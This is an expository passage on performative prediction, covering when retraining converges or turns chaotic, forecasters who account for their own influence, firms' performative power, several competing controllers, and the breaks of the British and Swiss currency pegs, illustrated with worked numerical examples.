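A controller can also keep part of its policy fixed while the rest changes. The boiler's owner might let a learning thermostat revise all of its policy except a maximum of 22 degrees. If the thermostat could remove that limit, forecasts of the room's temperature would have to include the chance that it will. A mechanical cut-out that the thermostat can't alter avoids this, because it removes the thermostat's ability to heat the room above 22 degrees.

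## How the balance changes as influence grows

If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example to describe a gap in machine-learning theory. The usual theory assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. A bank that acts on its model's predictions changes the data, so the assumption fails. Perdomo and colleagues asked how strong this influence can become before ordinary training stops working.

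### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results from using it. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a case $z$, such as the squared error, then the model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases it helps to bring about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use. A bank with a stable model has no reason to replace it, because retraining on new data gives the same model again. A stable model is a fixed point, like the pollster's forecast of 54%.

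The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' example, an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because the event then happens 75% of the time, and its mean squared error is 0.188. The optimal forecast is 83%. The event then happens only 77% of the time, but exaggerating lowers the mean squared error to 0.183, just as it lowered the error of the forecaster who announced that a bank was certain to fail.

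### How much influence retraining can stand

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what happens as influence grows. An outcome would average 12 if nobody forecast it, and every unit in the public forecast lowers it by $\lambda$, perhaps because people avoid predicted crowds. The outcome is a distance from some normal level, so it can be negative. With $f$ for the forecast, $y$ for the outcome and $w$ for noise with a standard deviation of 1,

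$$y = 12 - \lambda f + w$$

The forecaster starts with a forecast of zero. After each forecast, she collects enough outcomes to average out the noise and then, like the pollster, announces the result as her next forecast.

| Forecast | Influence λ = 0.5 | Influence λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | −2.4 |
| Third | 9 | 14.88 |
| Fourth | 7.5 | −5.86 |
| Eventually | 8 | grows without limit |

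A forecast of $12/(1+\lambda)$ would come true on average. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that forecast by $-\lambda$, so the forecasts converge to it if $\lambda$ is below 1 and diverge if $\lambda$ is above 1.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the model. Let $\gamma$ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and let $\beta$ measure how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

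$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

For squared error in the example above, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is $\lambda$, so the condition is again $\lambda < 1$. Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. The stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak, so a forecaster who ignores her own effect loses little.

A forecaster with more influence can try changing her forecast more gradually. Suppose she moves it only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the latest result. The distance from the correct forecast then changes by a factor of $1-\eta(1+\lambda)$, and the forecasts converge only if

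$$\eta < \frac{2}{1+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1.2, moving half of the way works very well, because each round reduces the distance to a tenth of what it was. When $\lambda$ is 9, she has to move less than a fifth of the way.

If she updates after every outcome, she also reacts to noise, and her influence feeds that reaction back into the next outcome. Her mean squared error settles at $2/(2-\eta(1+\lambda))$. For a learning rate of 0.1, this gives a typical error of 1.04 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 1.41 when it is 9 and 4.5 when it is 18. At 19 the error grows without limit. A rate of 0.01 would keep the forecasts stable for any $\lambda$ below 199, but with $\lambda$ at 0.5 she would need 46 rounds to halve an initial mistake, which is a serious handicap if the 12 keeps changing.

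### Chaos at a fixed learning rate

In the invented example, nothing limits how extreme the forecasts can get. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters whose forecasts stay within bounds. Each forecaster combines several pieces of information, using non-negative weights that add up to one. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to that forecaster's $\lambda$. After every round, each forecaster shifts weight towards the information that would have reduced its error on the latest data.

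Under some technical conditions, the weights provably settle at the best possible values if the learning rates are small enough. But with two pieces of information and any fixed learning rates, the system provably becomes chaotic once the collective influence, the sum of all the $\lambda$s, is large enough. The collective influence can be large because there are many forecasters or because a single one is very influential.

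One of Piliouras and Yu's simulations has a single forecaster with an influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05. The best weight on the first piece of information is 0.7. If the forecaster starts with a weight of 0.2, their formula gives next weights of 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The weights can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so they keep jumping around inside it instead of diverging. According to the same formula, a small deviation from 0.7 would die out at this learning rate only if the influence were below about 8.5.

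Their definition of chaos requires infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come together and separate again, but a typical starting point may not be one of them. The simulations add useful evidence because they show irregular behaviour from an ordinary start, even when the forecaster has only noisy data.

Each of these forecasters also mistakenly treats the latest data as fixed, ignoring its own part in producing them. The theorem therefore shows how strong influence affects learners that ignore it. A single forecaster that knew its influence could choose a weight of 0.7 at once and keep it.

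### Forecasters who allow for their own effect

In the invented example, a forecaster who knows $\lambda$ announces $12/(1+\lambda)$ in the first round. Noise is her only source of error, so her typical error is 1 whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 500.

If she underestimates $\lambda$ by 10%, she announces $12/(1+0.9\lambda)$, and the outcome falls short of her forecast by an average of

$$\frac{1.2\,\lambda}{1+0.9\,\lambda}$$

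This is 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 0.7 when it is 1.2 and 1.2 when it is 10. It levels off near 1.3, because a more influential forecaster also announces a smaller number. Even with the noise included, her typical error never exceeds 1.7. Her influence can therefore grow very large without ruining her forecasts, as long as her estimate of it stays roughly proportional to its true value.

Errors in the announcement are more dangerous. If a misprint changes the published number by 0.1, the outcome moves too, and the miss is $0.1(1+\lambda)$. The miss grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, from 0.15 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 to 10 when $\lambda$ is 99.

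A forecaster who doesn't know $\lambda$ can find it by experiment. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, forecasts of 0 and 4 lead to average outcomes of 12 and 7.2. The outcome fell by 4.8 when the forecast rose by 4, so she can infer that $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the correct forecast is 5.45. Two trials are enough to find this forecast, although retraining diverges at this value of $\lambda$. If she observes 25 outcomes after each forecast, noise leaves a standard error of about 0.07 in her estimate of $\lambda$. As in closed-loop identification, she should run the trials before her forecasts stop varying.

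Research on such learners started soon after the first paper. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal and gave conditions under which a learner can minimise performative risk directly. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner that knows the form of its own effect but only has data from before its first prediction. If the effect depends linearly on the model's output, the learner can estimate without bias how well any model would do after deployment. Likewise, someone who knew $\lambda$ and the original average of 12 could work out the error of every possible forecast without publishing one.

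This kind of knowledge is hard to get when the people in the data differ from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the population of possible users. In its worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data but is wrong about the population. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

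### When there are many parameters to find

A strong influence is easy to allow for when there is only one number to forecast. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that for models with many parameters, retraining finds a stable model quickly when $\rho$ is below 1, but just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The problem is this hard even if the loss is a squared error and the data respond linearly, as long as each parameter has to stay within limits. The result covers the worst case, so many particular problems could still be easy.

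Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided this obstacle by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Their method relies on regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard learning methods have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that a random choice among all the models such a learner has used so far is close to stable, however strongly and abruptly people respond.

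This is consistent with Piliouras and Yu's result on chaos, because their learners keep a fixed learning rate, while the methods that Farina and Perdomo recommend take smaller and smaller steps. One such method is to train on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the invented example, the forecaster would announce the average of all earlier results, so each new result would count for less and her forecasts would converge for every $\lambda$.

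The forecasts could still be badly wrong early on. With $\lambda$ at 9 and no noise, they run 12, −42 and 102, and the error climbs to about 1,500 before it shrinks to zero at the tenth update. This is consistent with a guarantee about the long-run average. The theorem assumes a limit on the loss in each round, but that limit could be high.

A stable mixture can also forecast poorly. Farina and Perdomo discuss an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is one half or less and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who retrains on the latest result alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. One who averages all past results settles near one half and misses by about one half. Her explained share is zero, even though no public forecast can do better here.

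### Accurate but uninformative forecasts

Influence can also improve the forecaster's record. Suppose people do whatever she predicts, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that $y = f + w$. Her forecast error is then just the noise, whichever forecast she makes. If she picks her forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 5, they explain 96% of the variance in the outcome. Her record would look excellent on both measures, although she knows nothing about the people or their circumstances.

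Forecasts can pass every test of calibration and still give people almost no information. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that correct public forecasts exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in people's responses. His proof assumes that forecasts affect the outcome but not the information the forecaster uses to make them.

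He then showed that this may be of little use. In one example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated, but the event is no more predictable than a coin toss, and the mean squared error is 0.25. If she always announces 0%, the event happens 1% of the time and the mean squared error falls to 0.01. Always announcing 100% gives the same error.

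In Ashby's terms, she has regulated the outcome by reducing its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. The forecast of 0% is useful for knowing whether the event will occur, but not for knowing what would have happened without the forecast.

### Performative power

Companies differ in how far they can do this. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of a firm's ability to change people's behaviour. Let $z(u)$ be the present data of person $u$, such as the hours she spends on a kind of video, and $z_f(u)$ what they would be if the firm took action $f$. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could produce among the $N$ people in the population:

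$$P = \max_{f}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\,z_f(u))\big]$$

A firm can reduce its prediction errors by fitting a better model to people as they are (learning) or by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict (steering). For example, a video platform can steer by rewarding video makers for being consistent. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can improve on ordinary learning by at most $4LP$, where $L$ is how fast the loss changes as the data change and $P$ is the firm's power to change people's behaviour. A firm with little power therefore gains almost nothing by trying to steer.

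The bound doesn't imply that a powerful firm gains much. In the invented example with $\lambda$, the forecaster can move the outcome a long way but cannot reduce the noise, so the best she can do is forecast the fixed point. Steering makes an outcome more predictable only if some reachable outcomes are less uncertain than others, as in Perdomo's example.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, a firm accepts or rejects people, who may change themselves to qualify. The firm's power depends on how much its service is worth to them compared with the alternatives, because nobody will spend more money or effort on qualifying than they gain from being accepted. A monopoly has the most power if it can set a different rule for each person.

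Estimating the effect of one action gives a lower bound on performative power. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the order in which a platform displays items. Suppose 30% of viewers choose an item when it appears first and 20% when it appears second. The platform can then change the choices of at least 10% of viewers by swapping the top two items, and might change more by hiding one of them. Adding up the effect over all viewers assumes that one viewer's choice doesn't influence another's.

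Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) applies this to Google's power over the traffic to a shopping comparison site. Google can influence only the visitors who arrive through its search engine. If 60% of the site's visitors come from Google, and a lower position in the results would halve that number, then Google can move at least 30% of the site's traffic.

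*An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks. Such an experiment can show that a search engine can redirect people, but not that the company uses this ability to make them more predictable.

### Several strong controllers

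A controller that knows its own influence exactly may still share its environment with others. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of several banks that each train a model to predict loan defaults, where all the banks' predictions affect who applies for loans in future.

In the invented example, four forecasters each have an influence of 0.3. Any one of them could safely retrain alone, since 0.3 is well below 1. If all four start at zero and retrain at the same time, their combined influence is 1.2, and their forecasts diverge exactly as in the table. Physical control can have the same problem. If a room is 3 degrees too cold and two people each add 3 degrees of heating, it becomes 3 degrees too warm. If both keep correcting the full deviation, the temperature swings back and forth forever, although either person alone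 would have fixed it in one step.

Even if a forecaster knows the formula, her rivals' forecasts can still add to her error. Suppose a rival's forecasts have an influence of 2, and she can predict them only to within 1 unit. This adds 2 units to her error, twice the natural noise. As the rival's influence grows, a larger share of the forecaster's uncertainty comes from not knowing what the rival will forecast next. Her own forecasts create the same uncertainty for the rival.

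*Does More Flexible Pricing Always Pay?* (Wang, Chai and Yang, 2026) models two online sellers who can also choose how quickly to adjust their prices. Faster adjustment is profitable at first, so both sellers speed up. Past a certain speed, prices can become unstable, and in some simulations profits fell. A speed limit set by the platform could restore stability. The model resembles the rule for $\eta$ above, except that competition pushes the learning rate towards instability. The model does not show whether real sellers behave this way.

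Farina and Perdomo show that if every forecaster uses a method with no long-run regret, the joint history of their models is close to stable, regardless of how many forecasters there are or how much influence they have. This means that no forecaster could have done much better on the data that occurred by using one fixed model throughout. The forecasts may still have changed a great deal from round to round.

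Competition also reduces each firm's power. Hardt and colleagues considered a market whose customers divide evenly among many firms. As the number of firms grows, each gains less from steering, and the market approaches a performatively stable point. A monopoly, or a cartel that acts as one, would choose the optimal point. In the example of an event with a 70% chance, a monopolist announces 83% and many small firms announce 75%. The event is slightly more predictable under the monopoly because only the monopolist finds it worthwhile to exaggerate. In Hardt and colleagues' model, two competing firms are enough to eliminate performative power if customers always switch to the better offer.

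Together, these results imply that one dominant controller that understands its influence may face a more predictable environment than many small controllers do. A few strong rivals that adjust quickly may face a less predictable environment than either. The theory does not establish which arrangement is most common.

### Two currency pegs

Central banks that fix an exchange rate have strong control over it, and their results are public. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism and committed to keeping the pound above about 2.78 German marks, which it did for almost two years. During that time, Germany's central bank kept interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, which made the limit costly to defend while Britain was in recession.

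On 16 September 1992 traders sold pounds on a huge scale. The Bank of England bought pounds with its foreign reserves, and the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. That evening the government left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. Within weeks the pound was more than 10% below its old lower limit. The Treasury later put the cost at about £3.3 billion. George Soros's fund, which had bet against the pound, made about $1 billion.

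The Swiss limit described earlier ended differently. The Swiss National Bank was holding its currency down by buying euros with francs it created itself, so it could not run out of francs. By the end of 2014 it held foreign currency worth about 500 billion francs, roughly three-quarters of the country's annual output. The European Central Bank was about to start buying large amounts of government bonds, which would weaken the euro and force the Swiss to buy even more euros to defend the limit. The Swiss National Bank chose to end the policy, and the euro briefly fell below one franc.

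In both cases, another strong controller pursuing its own target had made the peg more expensive to keep. Both pegs also differ from the example with $\lambda$, where influence never runs out. The British authorities had a lot of influence over the pound until they reached the limits of their reserves and their willingness to raise interest rates. The X-29 reached a similar limit when its control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could.

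The cases differ in what the controllers could foresee. The break probably surprised the British government too, since it would hardly have spent so much on staying in if it had known in the morning that it would leave by the evening. Ministers had insisted that they would not devalue, but this is weak evidence of what they expected, because a government defending a peg has to say so whatever it believes. The Swiss bank knew its decision before the markets did, but it could not know how far the franc would rise, and in 2011 it could hardly have named the date it would change its policy.

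Suppose a currency typically moves by 0.6% a day when it floats and by 0.1% a day under a peg, but on one day in a thousand the peg breaks and the currency jumps by 15%.

| Forecaster | Typical error, one day ahead |
|---|---|
| Anyone, floating currency | 0.6% |
| Outsider, pegged currency | 0.48% |
| Controller forced to abandon the peg | 0.48% |
| Controller that chooses the day, but may misjudge the jump by 5 points | 0.19% |

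By this measure, the peg makes the currency only slightly more predictable to outsiders, and it exposes them to a forecasting error 25 times the usual daily movement of a floating currency. The currency becomes much more predictable to a controller that chooses the day the peg changes. The controller loses that advantage if someone else can force the change, and over longer horizons it also has to forecast its own policy.

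A currency peg can break abruptly even when traders see the break coming. Paul Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) describes a government whose spending gradually drains the reserves behind a peg. Traders who foresee the end buy all the remaining reserves at once, before the government runs out, and the peg collapses. The exchange rate itself does not jump in that model, because traders would have exploited any jump they expected. The large jumps of 1992 and 2015 therefore suggest that most traders did not know the date, although some had bet on a break.

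*The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (Obstfeld and Rogoff, 1995) found that, apart from some very small or unusual economies, only a handful of countries had kept a tightly fixed exchange rate for five years or more. Some pegs have lasted much longer. Hong Kong has tied its dollar to the US dollar since 1983, and Denmark has kept its krone close to the mark and then the euro since the 1980s. But for most pegs, a forecaster looking five years ahead should have given more weight to the chance that the policy would change than to the small daily movements it allowed.
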